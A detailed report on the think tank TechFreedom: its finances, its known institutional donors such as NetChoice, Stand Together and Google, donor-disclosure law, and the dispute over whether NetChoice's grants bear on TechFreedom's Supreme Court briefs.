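# TechFreedom's funding and the dispute over its independence

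## TechFreedom and the donors known from public records

TechFreedom is a small, broadly libertarian technology policy think tank in Washington, D.C. Its founder, Berin Szóka, is a lawyer who worked on telecommunications, satellite and internet matters and then for another think tank, the Progress and Freedom Foundation. He formed TechFreedom in 2010 and launched it in 2011. He is still its president but now covers transatlantic internet law from Europe, according to his contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, *Berin Szóka*. TechFreedom had 11 staff in 2022. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it is exempt from income tax and its donors can deduct their gifts. On its website, TechFreedom calls itself non-partisan and describes its purpose as "promoting the progress of technology that improves the human condition".

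In practice this means opposing much proposed regulation. TechFreedom testifies at hearings, comments on draft rules, writes to officials and files amicus briefs, which are written arguments from someone outside a court case. It wants Congress to leave alone Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. *TechFreedom*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's website for tracking advocacy groups, mentions a January 2023 Supreme Court brief defending Section 230. It also mentions a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee two months later, which TechFreedom signed alongside the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. TechFreedom has also opposed measures that would push websites to check users' ages, including two Utah bills on social media and minors. Its independence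 is disputed because large internet companies hold similar views on several of these questions, and some of them fund its work, directly or through others.

### How a donation becomes public

Most of the public evidence about TechFreedom's money comes from tax returns. Most US tax-exempt organisations file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and most of it is open to the public. TechFreedom's Form 990 covers its income, its spending, its directors and the pay of its senior staff. The public copy leaves out the names of large donors, so anyone who wants to identify them has to look at the donors' own records.

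A tax-exempt grant-maker that files Form 990 lists in Schedule I each US organisation to which it gave more than $5,000 that year, with the amount and purpose. Searching other organisations' schedules for TechFreedom therefore reveals donors that TechFreedom's own return does not identify.

This method has a large gap because ordinary companies don't file Form 990. A direct gift from Google or Meta leaves no public tax record on the company's side, so it becomes known only if the company or the recipient discloses it. Trade associations, which companies fund to represent their shared interests, do file the form, so their grants are visible even when their members' direct gifts are not. For that reason alone, the known donors will lean towards associations and foundations.

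Nearly all the grants to TechFreedom are listed as "general support" or "general operating", meaning they fund the organisation's work as a whole rather than a named project. No one can therefore show whether such a grant helped pay for a particular brief or paper.

### Finances

The non-profit newsroom ProPublica collects TechFreedom's tax returns on its page *Techfreedom*, which has detailed figures from 2013 to 2024. Revenue roughly tripled between 2013 and 2023 and then fell.

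| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $530,903 | $545,275 | −$14,372 | $244,665 |
| 2018 | $739,051 | $741,285 | −$2,234 | $95,364 |
| 2020 | $1,262,215 | $882,698 | +$379,517 | $629,487 |
| 2021 | $1,262,524 | $1,255,689 | +$6,835 | $636,322 |
| 2022 | $1,579,008 | $1,666,722 | −$87,714 | $548,608 |
| 2023 | $1,651,644 | $1,855,237 | −$203,593 | $345,015 |
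| 2024 | $1,459,546 | $1,701,551 | −$242,005 | $103,010 |

TechFreedom has always relied on contributions. It sells nothing and has almost no endowment income, and its revenue from sources other than contributions did not exceed $6,473 in any year from 2013 to 2024. Salaries made up about 71% of its spending in 2024, including $205,011 for Szóka and $165,011 for the chief operating officer, Daniel Benavente. The directors are unpaid. Their chair, Shane Tews, runs a consultancy and is a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute.

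TechFreedom usually ran small deficits in its early years. Surpluses from 2019 to 2021 built up a reserve, but three deficits in a row, totalling $533,312, used up most of it. Net assets (what an organisation owns minus what it owes) stood at $103,010 at the end of 2024, enough for about 22 days of spending at that year's rate. A slightly smaller sum at the end of 2018 would have lasted about 47 days, because TechFreedom was spending less than half as much. A think tank with so small a reserve cannot easily absorb the loss of a large donor. The size of individual grants therefore matters more than it would at a richer institution, though this is not evidence that any donor has used its leverage.

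As of March 2026, ProPublica listed no 2025 return for TechFreedom, which tends to file toward the end of the following year. Its returns for 2021 and 2022 each reached the IRS in November, according to Cause IQ's *TechFreedom*, a profile in a commercial database of non-profits. The 2024 figures are therefore the latest available here, and it is unclear whether the run of deficits continued.

### The known donors

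The evidence for TechFreedom's donors varies widely in quality. Two grants appear in the donors' own tax returns: Stand Together Trust's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 and Stand Together Chamber of Commerce's 2022 return (2023). A third, much smaller grant appears in a Schedule I on ProPublica, but the donor's identity is inferred. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, the company's yearly list of groups it supports, includes TechFreedom but gives no amount.

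Information on the other donors comes from third parties. Kindora's *Netchoice*, a profile in a database for grant-seekers, lists grants from the tax returns of NetChoice, a trade association that sues to block state internet laws and whose members include Google and Meta. Cause IQ does the same for NCTA, the cable industry's trade association. InfluenceWatch is the only source for two other donors.

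| Donor | Year | Amount | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | 2022–2024 | $1,065,000 in total | Third-party database of returns (Kindora) |
| Stand Together Trust | 2024 | $280,000 | Donor's own return (Stand Together Trust) |
| NCTA | 2022 | $50,000 | Third-party database of returns (Cause IQ) |
| Stand Together Chamber of Commerce | 2022 | $40,000 | Donor's own return (Stand Together Chamber of Commerce) |
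| Consumer Technology Association (probable) | Return filed in 2017 | $10,000 | Donor's Schedule I, filer inferred (ProPublica) |
| Google | 2025 | No figure | Donor's own list (Google) |
| Charles Koch Institute | 2019 | No figure | Third-party report (InfluenceWatch) |
| National Association of Broadcasters | 2019 | No figure | Third-party report (InfluenceWatch) |

The grants with known amounts for 2022 to 2024 add up to $1,435,000, or about 31% of TechFreedom's revenue in those three years. The share varies a good deal from year to year. In 2024 Stand Together Trust's grant was equal to about 19% of revenue and NetChoice's, at $365,000, to another 25%, so that two donors probably supplied some 44% of the year's income. ("Probably", because donor and recipient do not always book a grant in the same year.)

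Kindora dates the three NetChoice grants to 2023, 2024 and 2025, but these dates seem to be a year late. It lists a $580,000 grant from NetChoice to a group called Patriot Voices under 2025, while *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*, a press release from Issue One, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for social media, places the same grant in 2024. Cause IQ likewise gives a December 2023 date for a grant to TechFreedom that Kindora lists under 2024. Kindora also calls NetChoice a foundation, while ProPublica's *Netchoice* lists it as a business league. These discrepancies cast little doubt on the sums, one of which Cause IQ matches exactly, but the total is still second-hand, unlike the two Stand Together grants.

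### Koch-linked money

Stand Together is a family of organisations around the industrialist Charles Koch, a long-standing funder of free-market causes. They file separate returns but are easily confused. Cause IQ, for instance, names only "Stand Together" as the source of the $40,000 grant, which came from Stand Together Chamber of Commerce. In the same year, the Chamber gave $60 million to the campaigning group Americans for Prosperity and $26.5 million to that group's political arm. TechFreedom's grant was the third-smallest of the ten it listed. In its return, the Chamber describes its grantees as groups "whose activities advance the organization's goals" and discloses little else about its reasons for funding them.

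The much larger grant in 2024, of $280,000, came from Stand Together Trust, whose legal name is The Seminar Network, Inc. Its tax return shows that it received $63 million that year from the Charles Koch Charitable Fund. TechFreedom's grant was about a fifth of one per cent of the almost $132 million that Stand Together Trust gave away, but nearly three times TechFreedom's net assets at the end of the year.

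Some of the Trust's largest other grants went to education groups that have little to do with technology regulation, including $7.9 million to the VELA Education Fund and $5.8 million to Khan Academy. Its policy grants went to libertarian institutions such as the Cato Institute ($1.9 million) and the Reason Foundation ($1.1 million), but also to the Brookings Institution ($50,000) and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group ($220,000). According to the return, the Trust's award letters forbid recipients to spend the money on lobbying or political purposes and may require them to report how they used it. Recipients can still spend it on policy papers and court briefs, which make up most of a think tank's work.

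If InfluenceWatch is right about the Charles Koch Institute in 2019, Koch-linked bodies have supported TechFreedom in at least three separate years, which suggests an ongoing relationship. Koch money fits the critics' account less well than technology money does, since Koch's fortune comes from an industrial conglomerate and his network has funded opposition to many kinds of regulation. But the Trust also has a financial interest in technology. In 2024 it put $4.5 million into Trust Ventures AI Fund, of which it owned 99.79%.

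### Cable, broadcasting and consumer electronics

NCTA gave TechFreedom $50,000, described as "2022 General Support", which equaled about 3% of TechFreedom's revenue that year. The evidence for funding from the National Association of Broadcasters, which represents radio and television stations, is weaker. InfluenceWatch cites only a search of ProPublica's database, without giving an amount or a specific tax return.

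The $10,000 grant is listed in a Schedule I that most likely belongs to the Consumer Technology Association, the trade body for the electronics industry. By far the largest grant in it, $1,025,000, went to that association's own foundation, and two of the smaller ones went to recipients in Nevada, where the association holds its annual trade show. The same donor gave TechFreedom much less than it gave Public Knowledge, a consumer group, which received $50,000, or the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which received $40,000 each.

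Cable companies and internet platforms spent years on opposite sides of net neutrality, the principle that broadband providers should treat all traffic alike. Support from both makes it harder to argue that TechFreedom serves a single industry, although a think tank could still serve different donors on different issues.

### Google's list

Google is the only large technology company that has itself disclosed direct support for TechFreedom. It includes TechFreedom on a list of groups that receive "the most substantial contributions" from its US government affairs and public policy team. The listing dates back to at least June 2021, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites a Gizmodo article from that month.

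The list doesn't give amounts or purposes, or define what counts as substantial. It also covers only one team's budget, so money from elsewhere in the company would not appear. The list shows that Google's policy staff pay TechFreedom and consider the payment one of their larger ones, but not whether it makes up 2% or 20% of TechFreedom's income.

A place on the list also does not imply agreement with Google. The list has more than 350 names, many of them local chambers of commerce, and its policy groups span the political spectrum. They include the libertarian Cato Institute, the ACLU, Public Knowledge, which has backed tougher rules for online platforms, and American Compass, a conservative group critical of the big technology companies. Google evidently pays some organisations that argue against its interests, perhaps for access or goodwill, or because it values part of their work.

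Google states in *Transparency*, a policy page last updated in February 2026, that it respects the independence of the groups it supports and does not endorse everything they do. It forbids trade associations and other tax-exempt recipients to use its money for political expenditures, and reserves the right to stop funding any that do. This adds little for TechFreedom, because federal law already bars 501(c)(3) charities from election campaigns. Like TechFreedom, Google supports Section 230, which it calls "foundational to the Internet".

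NetChoice is also on the list, so Google's money may reach TechFreedom both directly and through NetChoice, which Google helps to fund. It is impossible to work out how much comes through NetChoice. The association took in $34.1 million in 2022 and $15.3 million in 2023, almost all of it in contributions, and the public figures do not break that income down by member. Because Google's dues are pooled with those of other members, it makes little sense to attribute a particular NetChoice grant to Google.

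### Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

Commentators often name Facebook, now Meta, as a TechFreedom donor. InfluenceWatch does so in its opening lines and cites a 2021 article by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, for TechFreedom's ties to both Google and Facebook. InfluenceWatch gives no amount, tax return or company list to support its claim about Facebook.

No known primary record shows a direct gift to TechFreedom from Meta, Amazon or Microsoft. This is weak evidence that no such gift exists, because companies have to publish so little. Direct gifts from Meta do sometimes surface. Issue One found in tax documents that Meta gave another non-profit, the Stop Child Predators Partnership, $50,410 in 2023 and $75,000 in 2024. For TechFreedom, public records support only an indirect financial link to Meta, through Meta's membership of NetChoice.

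## What TechFreedom discloses about its donors and what stays unnamed

TechFreedom must name its largest donors to the IRS every year but not to the public, and its website does not name them. But readers can work out from its 2023 tax return how heavily it relies on a few large donors.

### What the law requires

Charities report their large donors in Schedule B, an attachment to Form 990. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) normally require a 501(c)(3) charity to list the name, address and contribution amount of everyone who gave $5,000 or more during the year. A charity that gets at least a third of its money from a broad base of donors can use a higher threshold and list only those who gave more than 2% of the year's contributions. TechFreedom qualified in 2023, when it took in $1,651,644, so it had to identify to the IRS only donors who gave more than about $33,000.

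The public learns even less, because a charity can leave donors' names and addresses out of the public copy of its return. It should still disclose the amounts unless they would clearly identify the donor. But in the electronic copy of TechFreedom's 2023 return on Siviq, a database of non-profit tax filings, the word "RESTRICTED" replaces every name, address and amount in Schedule B.

Private foundations and political organisations do not get this protection, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. If a charity named contributors in its application for tax-exempt status, those names are also public.

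### The argument over donor privacy

Supporters of donor privacy argue that people will stop giving to controversial causes if their names might become public. Their main legal victory is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. California wanted every charity raising money in the state to give its attorney general a full Schedule B, including donors' names. Two conservative charities refused, saying that disclosure would deter donors and expose them to reprisals. One was the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the sister charity of the Koch-backed campaigning group Americans for Prosperity.

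The Court struck down California's rule by six votes to three. According to the official summary of *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) on Justia, the majority found that the state did not use the forms to start investigations and wanted them mainly for convenience. California's plan to keep the names from the public made no difference. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that the state could keep them private, noting in *Supreme Court Ruling in California Donor Disclosure Case Protects Right of Association* that California had accidentally published the donors of thousands of charities on its website.

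In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that First Choice, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, could challenge a New Jersey subpoena for its donors' identities in federal court, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such demands discourage people from associating "even when those demands contemplate disclosure only to government officials", as quoted in Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026). Donor privacy also has support beyond the right. Hundreds of organisations backed the challenge to California's donor disclosure rule, and Chief Justice John Roberts said they "span the ideological spectrum", according to ABA Journal's *Donor disclosure requirement violates First Amendment rights of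 association, SCOTUS rules*.

California argued that donor names help it police fraud and self-dealing by charities, an aim the Court accepted as important. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented and suggested that the ruling could also weaken disclosure rules for campaign contributions, according to legal journalist Amy Howe's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021).

Campaigners against the technology companies care more about influence than fraud. Michael Beckel, research director at Issue One, argues that the public deserves to know whether a group is independent or "carrying water for special interests". Issue One and its allies have launched a pledge that calls on non-profits to disclose any funding from or partnerships with large technology companies.

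The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since the court rulings limit what a government can demand, while the pledge is voluntary. *Bonta* did not change the duty to file Schedule B with the IRS, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Supreme Court strikes down California donor disclosure rules for charities*. Fear of reprisals is also a better reason to protect a private individual than to protect Google or NetChoice, whose support for TechFreedom is already public. TechFreedom could keep individuals' names private and still disclose its corporate and institutional donors.

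### What TechFreedom publishes

TechFreedom's *About* page describes its outlook on technology and lists its staff. Neither that page nor the version on TechFreedom's alternative website names any donors, explains what money TechFreedom accepts, or explains how it protects its work from donors' influence.

TechFreedom writes on its donation page that it could not do its work "without the support of individuals like yourself". The donors known from other records are all institutions, and the page does not mention them. Individuals may well give too, but public records would rarely show it.

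TechFreedom doesn't post its tax return on its website, according to the ratings service Charity Navigator, but anyone can read it on sites such as ProPublica. In its 2023 return, available through Siviq, TechFreedom states that it releases its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements according to "the public's need and approval from TechFreedom's treasurer". People with a "valid reason" may ask for them, and the treasurer will provide them "if appropriate". TechFreedom does not explain what makes a reason valid. Its list of officers and directors gives no one the title of treasurer, although it names Szóka as the person who keeps its books.

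TechFreedom also says that it checks compliance with its conflict-of-interest policy every year and that no conflicts have occurred. Such policies usually cover the private interests of directors and staff, for example when a charity hires a director's company. Readers can therefore learn little from this statement about whether donors influence TechFreedom's work.

TechFreedom reported three voting directors in 2023 and described all three as independent, which broadly means that they do not work for it or have significant business dealings with it. But it listed four people as directors, and two of them, Szóka and Benavente, are paid employees. That leaves only Tews and Dan Compton as possible independent directors. The mismatch may be a clerical error. TechFreedom's 2024 return on ProPublica includes another unpaid director, John Stephenson.

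The board approves senior staff's pay and receives the tax return before TechFreedom files it. An independent accountant audited the 2023 accounts, but TechFreedom reported having no whistleblower policy and no policy on keeping records.

TechFreedom reported spending $1,600 on lobbying in 2023, less than 0.1% of its total spending. It listed the whole sum under publications and broadcasts and answered "no" to the form's question about direct contact with legislators. Yet in a note to the same return, it wrote that it had contacted legislatures to influence their decisions on technology bills. The $1,600 is a poor guide to how much advocacy TechFreedom does, because lobbying for tax purposes means trying to influence legislation. That excludes court briefs and most comments on regulators' draft rules, which are a large part of TechFreedom's work.

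### What other groups disclose

Some groups in the same field publish much more about their donors. Fight for the Future, which campaigns for digital rights, lists supporters on its website in bands from $1,000 to $50,000 or more. The security expert Bruce Schneier appears among those who gave at least $5,000. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reports that about 60% of its revenue came from individuals in the year it describes.

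Tech Policy Press, the non-profit publication to which Szóka contributes, also has a written policy. In *About Us*, its editors explain where their initial funding came from and state that donors have no say in editorial decisions. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise, but it gives them a standard to hold the organisation to.

Critics of the technology industry don't always name all their donors either. The Tech Transparency Project, which investigates large technology companies, gave reporters tax filings on American Edge, an advocacy group that Facebook had helped to fund. When the reporters asked about the project's own donors, it replied, "we don't release a comprehensive list of our donors", according to *Reporting Live From This Glass House* on the technology blog Pixel Envy.

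The project names several funders, including the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations, and says it takes no corporate donations. But in 2016 *Fortune* reported that the software company Oracle, a rival of Google, was one of its donors, as Pixel Envy's *My 'Not a Shadowy Nonprofit Group' T-Shirt Has People Asking Questions* points out. The project discloses more than TechFreedom does, but not enough for outsiders to know who pays for most of its work.

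### How much comes from large donors

TechFreedom's tax return includes the public support test, which a charity uses to show that enough of its money comes from a broad base of donors. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2026) set the usual threshold at one third of total support over five years. Money from the general public, government bodies and other public charities counts towards that third.

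The IRS counts one donor's gifts toward a charity's public share only up to 2% of the charity's total support, and it treats a donor and certain relatives or related companies as one donor. Any amount above that cap still counts toward total support but not toward the public share. The cap applies to trade associations as well as to companies, individuals and private foundations. In the IRS's worked example, a fictional Raisin Trade Association gives $27,000 to a charity whose cap is $12,000, so $15,000 does not count as public support.

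TechFreedom's figures for 2019 to 2023 work out as follows.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions | $6,743,279 |
| Other income | $490 |
| Total support | $6,743,769 |
| Cap per donor (2% of total support) | $134,875 |
| Money above the cap, from all large donors together | $4,396,774 (65% of total support) |
| Public support (contributions minus money above the cap) | $2,346,505 (34.8%) |
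| Public support needed to pass (one third) | $2,247,923 |

TechFreedom passed by less than $100,000. The previous year's result, 34.68%, was almost the same.

TechFreedom would not have lost its status immediately if its public support had fallen below a third. A charity that passed the test the year before keeps its status for another year, and one with at least 10% public support can qualify if other facts show that it depends on the public. But a charity that fails every available test becomes a private foundation, whose Schedule B is open to the public, including donors' names. A charity therefore needs a reasonably broad base of donors to keep its large donors anonymous.

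The same figures show that at most 17 donors can have exceeded the cap. Each donor above the cap adds the full $134,875 to public support, and $2,346,505 divided by $134,875 is 17.4. The true number is probably lower, because 17 such donors would leave only about $54,000 for everyone else over five years. That is less than the combined $90,000 that NCTA and Stand Together Chamber of Commerce gave in 2022 alone.

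These large donors supplied at least 67% of TechFreedom's support, however many there were. They gave an average of at least $393,000 each over the five years.

NetChoice was one of the donors that exceeded the cap. Its grants for 2022 and 2023 came to $700,000, according to Kindora, so about $565,000 of its money was above the cap. That is only 13% of the $4,396,774 above the cap from all donors. The other $3.8 million, or 57% of TechFreedom's total support, came from other donors or from earlier NetChoice grants that are not publicly known. None of the other known grants from those years was large enough to exceed the cap by itself, and Stand Together Trust didn't give its $280,000 until 2024. Some of the unexplained money may have come from Google, other companies, foundations or wealthy individuals.

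Funding could be even more concentrated than it appears from these figures, because the cap does not apply to gifts from other publicly supported charities. If such a charity gave TechFreedom $500,000, the whole sum would count as public support, as it would if hundreds of people had each given a small amount.

The calculation cannot show who the large donors were or whether they had any commercial interest in internet policy. TechFreedom should have a list of these donors, however, because the IRS tells charities to record everyone whose gifts exceed the cap, with the amounts for each year. The IRS also warns charities not to file the list with their return because it might become public.

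## NetChoice's grants and TechFreedom's court briefs

The best-documented dispute over TechFreedom's funding concerns NetChoice, which gave it money in the same years that TechFreedom supported NetChoice's lawsuits. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could moderate users' posts. The Texas law barred them from removing content because of its viewpoint, and Florida's was similar. NetChoice sued to block both. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Florida's law, while the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas one, according to the Liberty Justice Center, a legal group that filed its own brief in the cases. The Supreme Court heard the two cases together in February 2024 and sent both back to the lower courts that July.

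In April 2024, The Intercept's *The Gaping Hole in Supreme Court Rules for Tracking Links Between Litigants* reported that NetChoice had given TechFreedom $450,000 in 2022. TechFreedom did not mention the grant in the Supreme Court brief it filed in support of NetChoice in December 2023. According to The Intercept, a footnote indicated that TechFreedom had received no contributions directly supporting its work on the brief. Nothing suggests that the footnote was untrue or that TechFreedom broke the Court's rules.

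NetChoice gave more than $800,000 to organisations that backed its legal arguments as the cases moved towards the Supreme Court, and just over half went to TechFreedom. The Competitive Enterprise Institute received $150,000 in 2022 and signed a joint brief with three other groups. The brief did not mention NetChoice's money either.

### TechFreedom's position before the first known grant

TechFreedom had opposed laws of this kind before 2022. Its press release on the Supreme Court brief lists its earlier work on the subject, beginning with a March 2021 article, "No, Florida Can't Regulate Online Speech", which appeared before Florida enacted its law. The release also lists four earlier briefs in the two cases.

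| Date of brief | Court | Timing relative to the 2022 grant |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2021 | Eleventh Circuit | Before |
| 8 April 2022 | Fifth Circuit | Same year, order unknown |
| 17 May 2022 | Supreme Court (emergency request) | Same year, order unknown |
| 23 November 2022 | Supreme Court (whether to hear the case) | Same year, order unknown |
| December 2023 | Supreme Court (full case) | After |

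NetChoice's tax return lists the year of the grant but not the exact date, so only the last of these briefs certainly came after the grant.

That brief's main argument was not new either. Texas and Florida wanted the law to treat social media sites as common carriers, businesses such as railways that must serve all customers alike. Corbin Barthold, TechFreedom's director of appellate litigation, replied that these sites select and arrange speech, as newspapers do. TechFreedom had already published a paper on common carriage and the Florida law in September 2021.

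The 2022 grant therefore cannot explain why TechFreedom took this position. A group also did not need to be friendly to the industry to take it. A centre at New York University's Stern business school argued in its *NetChoice Amicus Brief* (2023) that the two states' restrictions on content moderation violated the First Amendment, but it also urged the Court not to shield social media companies from all regulation.

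The timing is less conclusive about industry money in general. The 2022 grant is only the earliest known from NetChoice, and Google, a NetChoice member, was already supporting TechFreedom by June 2021. A grant can also affect how much work a think tank does on a subject without changing its opinion. With less money, TechFreedom might have filed fewer briefs or had its lawyers work on something else.

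### The size of the grants

Kindora's database has the right amounts for the three grants but the wrong years, according to NetChoice's own returns. The copies on Siviq list $450,000 for TechFreedom in 2022, NetChoice's second-largest grant that year, and $250,000 in 2023, the largest of the 28 grants listed. In 2024 TechFreedom received $365,000, second only to the grant to Patriot Voices. The 2024 return is the latest available, so it is unclear whether NetChoice has given more since.

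The table compares the grants with TechFreedom's revenue, as given by ProPublica, and with NetChoice's total spending.

| Year | Grant | TechFreedom's revenue | Share of TechFreedom's revenue | Share of NetChoice's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $450,000 | $1,579,008 | 28.5% | 1.4% |
| 2023 | $250,000 | $1,651,644 | 15.1% | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $365,000 | $1,459,546 | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| Total | $1,065,000 | $4,690,198 | 22.7% | 1.6% |

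The yearly shares are approximate because NetChoice uses accrual accounting and may record a grant when it commits the money rather than when it pays. This affects the three-year figure less.

The grants mattered far more to TechFreedom than to NetChoice, which could have stopped giving and barely noticed the saving.

### The Supreme Court's disclosure rule

The Supreme Court requires a group filing an amicus brief to state whether anyone outside it contributed money "intended to fund the preparation or submission" of that brief. TechFreedom therefore did not have to disclose the $450,000 that NetChoice gave for its work as a whole, though it would have had to disclose even $5,000 given to write the December 2023 brief.

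Critics argue that this makes the rule nearly useless. A party to a case can fund a group that supports it in court, and neither has to tell the judges unless the money is earmarked for the brief. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from Rhode Island, told The Intercept that parties should not be able to lobby judges secretly by "funding and coordinating flotillas of amicus briefs".

TechFreedom's funding matters partly because judges and their staff may decide what to read based on who wrote it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg once said that her clerks sorted amicus briefs into piles to skip, skim or read, relying largely on the filer's identity. A clerk might treat a brief from an independent think tank differently from one by a group that NetChoice helps fund. However, a legal argument is no weaker because of who financed its author, and the justices can judge it for themselves. It is also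 often hard to tell whether an amicus brief influenced a decision.

### TechFreedom's and NetChoice's replies

Ari Cohn, then TechFreedom's free speech counsel, told The Intercept that TechFreedom had always complied fully with the Court's rules. He called it a principle that "nobody may purchase our opinions or legal positions". He added that "very nearly all" of TechFreedom's funding was general support, which it spent without direction or control by donors. Krista Chavez, a spokesperson for NetChoice, said NetChoice gave the groups only general support "with no strings attached" and had not funded any of their amicus briefs.

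These replies address the charge that NetChoice bought a brief or dictated its contents. No public evidence contradicts them, and TechFreedom's earlier writing makes them more believable. NetChoice's returns also support them, but only weakly. NetChoice described all 76 grants in its 2022, 2023 and 2024 returns as "general support", including $2.11 million to an advocacy group called 45Committee, so the label is little evidence of what donor and recipient understood in any particular case.

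General support can still help to produce briefs because it pays for staff, including the lawyers who do TechFreedom's court work. In 2022 TechFreedom paid Barthold $145,104 and Cohn $130,331. Together that was $275,435, equal to about 61% of what NetChoice gave that year. TechFreedom had other income, so NetChoice's money did not necessarily pay these two salaries. But a donor who wants more briefs of a certain kind can fund an organisation that already writes them.

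Neither reply addresses what would happen if TechFreedom changed its mind. Even if NetChoice attaches no conditions to a grant, it can decide the following year whether to give another, and TechFreedom's staff would know this. Tax returns don't show whether this affects their work, and as far as is publicly known, TechFreedom has not filed a brief against NetChoice, which would test the relationship.

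Cohn's point about compliance also doesn't settle whether TechFreedom should have told the Court more. The rule sets only a minimum for disclosure, and TechFreedom could have added a sentence to its footnote about NetChoice's general support.

### Senator Whitehouse's proposal

Whitehouse proposed a much broader rule in a bill to reform the Supreme Court. According to The Intercept, a group filing an amicus brief would have to identify every contribution from the past year that exceeded either $100,000 or 3% of the group's annual revenue. The donor's intention would no longer matter. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in 2023, but it did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

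All three NetChoice grants are well above $100,000, so only the time limit could have exempted them from disclosure. If "the past year" means the 12 months before filing, TechFreedom's brief of December 2023 would have had to disclose the $250,000 grant from 2023, provided that NetChoice had made it by then. The brief would not have had to disclose the larger grant from 2022 unless NetChoice made it in the last weeks of that year. The Court would have learned that NetChoice was a major donor, but probably not how much it had given in total.

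The proposal would have worked better for TechFreedom's two Supreme Court briefs in 2022. If TechFreedom received the $450,000 before filing either one, it would have had to disclose the whole sum.

### The proposed change in the appeals courts

Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure governs amicus briefs in federal appeals courts. Like the Supreme Court's rule, it covers outside money meant for the brief itself. Whitehouse and Representative Henry Johnson asked the judiciary to strengthen it, according to the U.S. Courts status page *Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse and Rep. Henry Johnson, Jr. (21-AP-C)*. The judges and lawyers who revise the rules then published a draft that would have covered some general support.

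Under that draft, a group would have had to disclose whether a party to the case or its lawyers had given or pledged at least 25% of the group's revenue. The test compared contributions in the 12 months before the brief with revenue in the group's previous financial year. It would have covered a grant from NetChoice but not one from Google, which was not a party.

The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules (2025) voted five to four to delete the test. The majority thought the test would be burdensome, especially for groups close to the 25% line, saw no serious problem for it to solve, and noted strong public opposition. Some opponents predicted that donors would evade it. The minority was unimpressed by objections from people who would have to disclose, and argued that public trust suffers when such ties come to light later. Some supporters wanted a 10% threshold.

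One opponent, the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2024), which had published TechFreedom's paper on common carriage, argued that the proposal burdened the First Amendment right of groups and their members to associate. WLF described it as a rule about members who give 25% of a group's revenue. But the draft test covered such members only if they were also parties to the case or the parties' lawyers, so it would have intruded much less on donors' privacy than the rule WLF described.

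The test would have had little effect in the Texas and Florida cases. Rule 29 doesn't govern the Supreme Court, so the test would have covered only the two appeals court briefs. TechFreedom filed the first before any known NetChoice grant. For the second, filed in April 2022, the threshold would have been $315,631, a quarter of TechFreedom's 2021 revenue. NetChoice's $450,000 was well above that, but TechFreedom would have had to disclose it only if NetChoice had given or pledged the money by the filing date.

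Even an identical test at the Supreme Court might not have covered the December 2023 brief, because the threshold then would have been $394,752 and NetChoice's 2023 grant was $250,000.

Whether TechFreedom had to disclose NetChoice's 2024 grant of $365,000 could have depended on when it filed a brief. For a brief filed in 2025, the threshold would have been a quarter of TechFreedom's 2024 revenue, or $364,887. The grant exceeded that by $113, so TechFreedom would have had to disclose it if it fell within the 12 months before filing. For a brief filed in 2024, the threshold would have been $412,911, and the grant alone would not have required disclosure. This supports the majority's worry about borderline cases, although a lower threshold such as 10% would have comfortably covered all three grants.

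The judiciary sent the amendment to the Supreme Court in September 2025 without the 25% test, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amicus Disclosure Requirements Pulled Over Privacy Worries* (2026). Senior judges had objected to another provision, which would have required groups to name new members who gave more than $100 towards a brief. The amendment never reached Congress, so it did not take effect on 1 December 2026 as planned.

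A revised version drops that provision. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure recommended this version to the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policymaking body, for its September 2026 session (*Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules*, 2026). The Supreme Court would still need to approve it, and Congress would then have a period to review it, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

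The revised text from the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules (2026) would require a group to disclose whether a party or its lawyers wrote any of the brief, helped pay for it, or have majority ownership or control of the group. NetChoice is not known to have written or helped pay for TechFreedom's briefs, or to have majority ownership or control of TechFreedom. TechFreedom could therefore still support NetChoice in an appeals court under the new rule without disclosing NetChoice's grants.

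## Whether TechFreedom's positions follow its donors' interests

Most published criticism of TechFreedom's funding concerns Google, not NetChoice. It comes from both a watchdog with a progressive parent organisation and conservatives who think internet companies silence them.

### The critics' charges

In October 2019 a House committee held a hearing on Section 230, at which a Google executive defended the law. Szóka posted a thread of nearly four dozen tweets. It began with TechFreedom's case for Section 230 and ended with attacks on the witnesses who disagreed. Two weeks later, in *Google's Chorus of (Paid) Supporters*, the Tech Transparency Project called him one of the loudest Google-funded defenders of the law on Twitter. It pointed out that Google had told investors that changes in this area of law could harm its business. It also wrote that Szóka had been "backing Google's agenda for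 over a decade", and that Google was funding his earlier employer, the Progress and Freedom Foundation, when the foundation published papers he had co-written.

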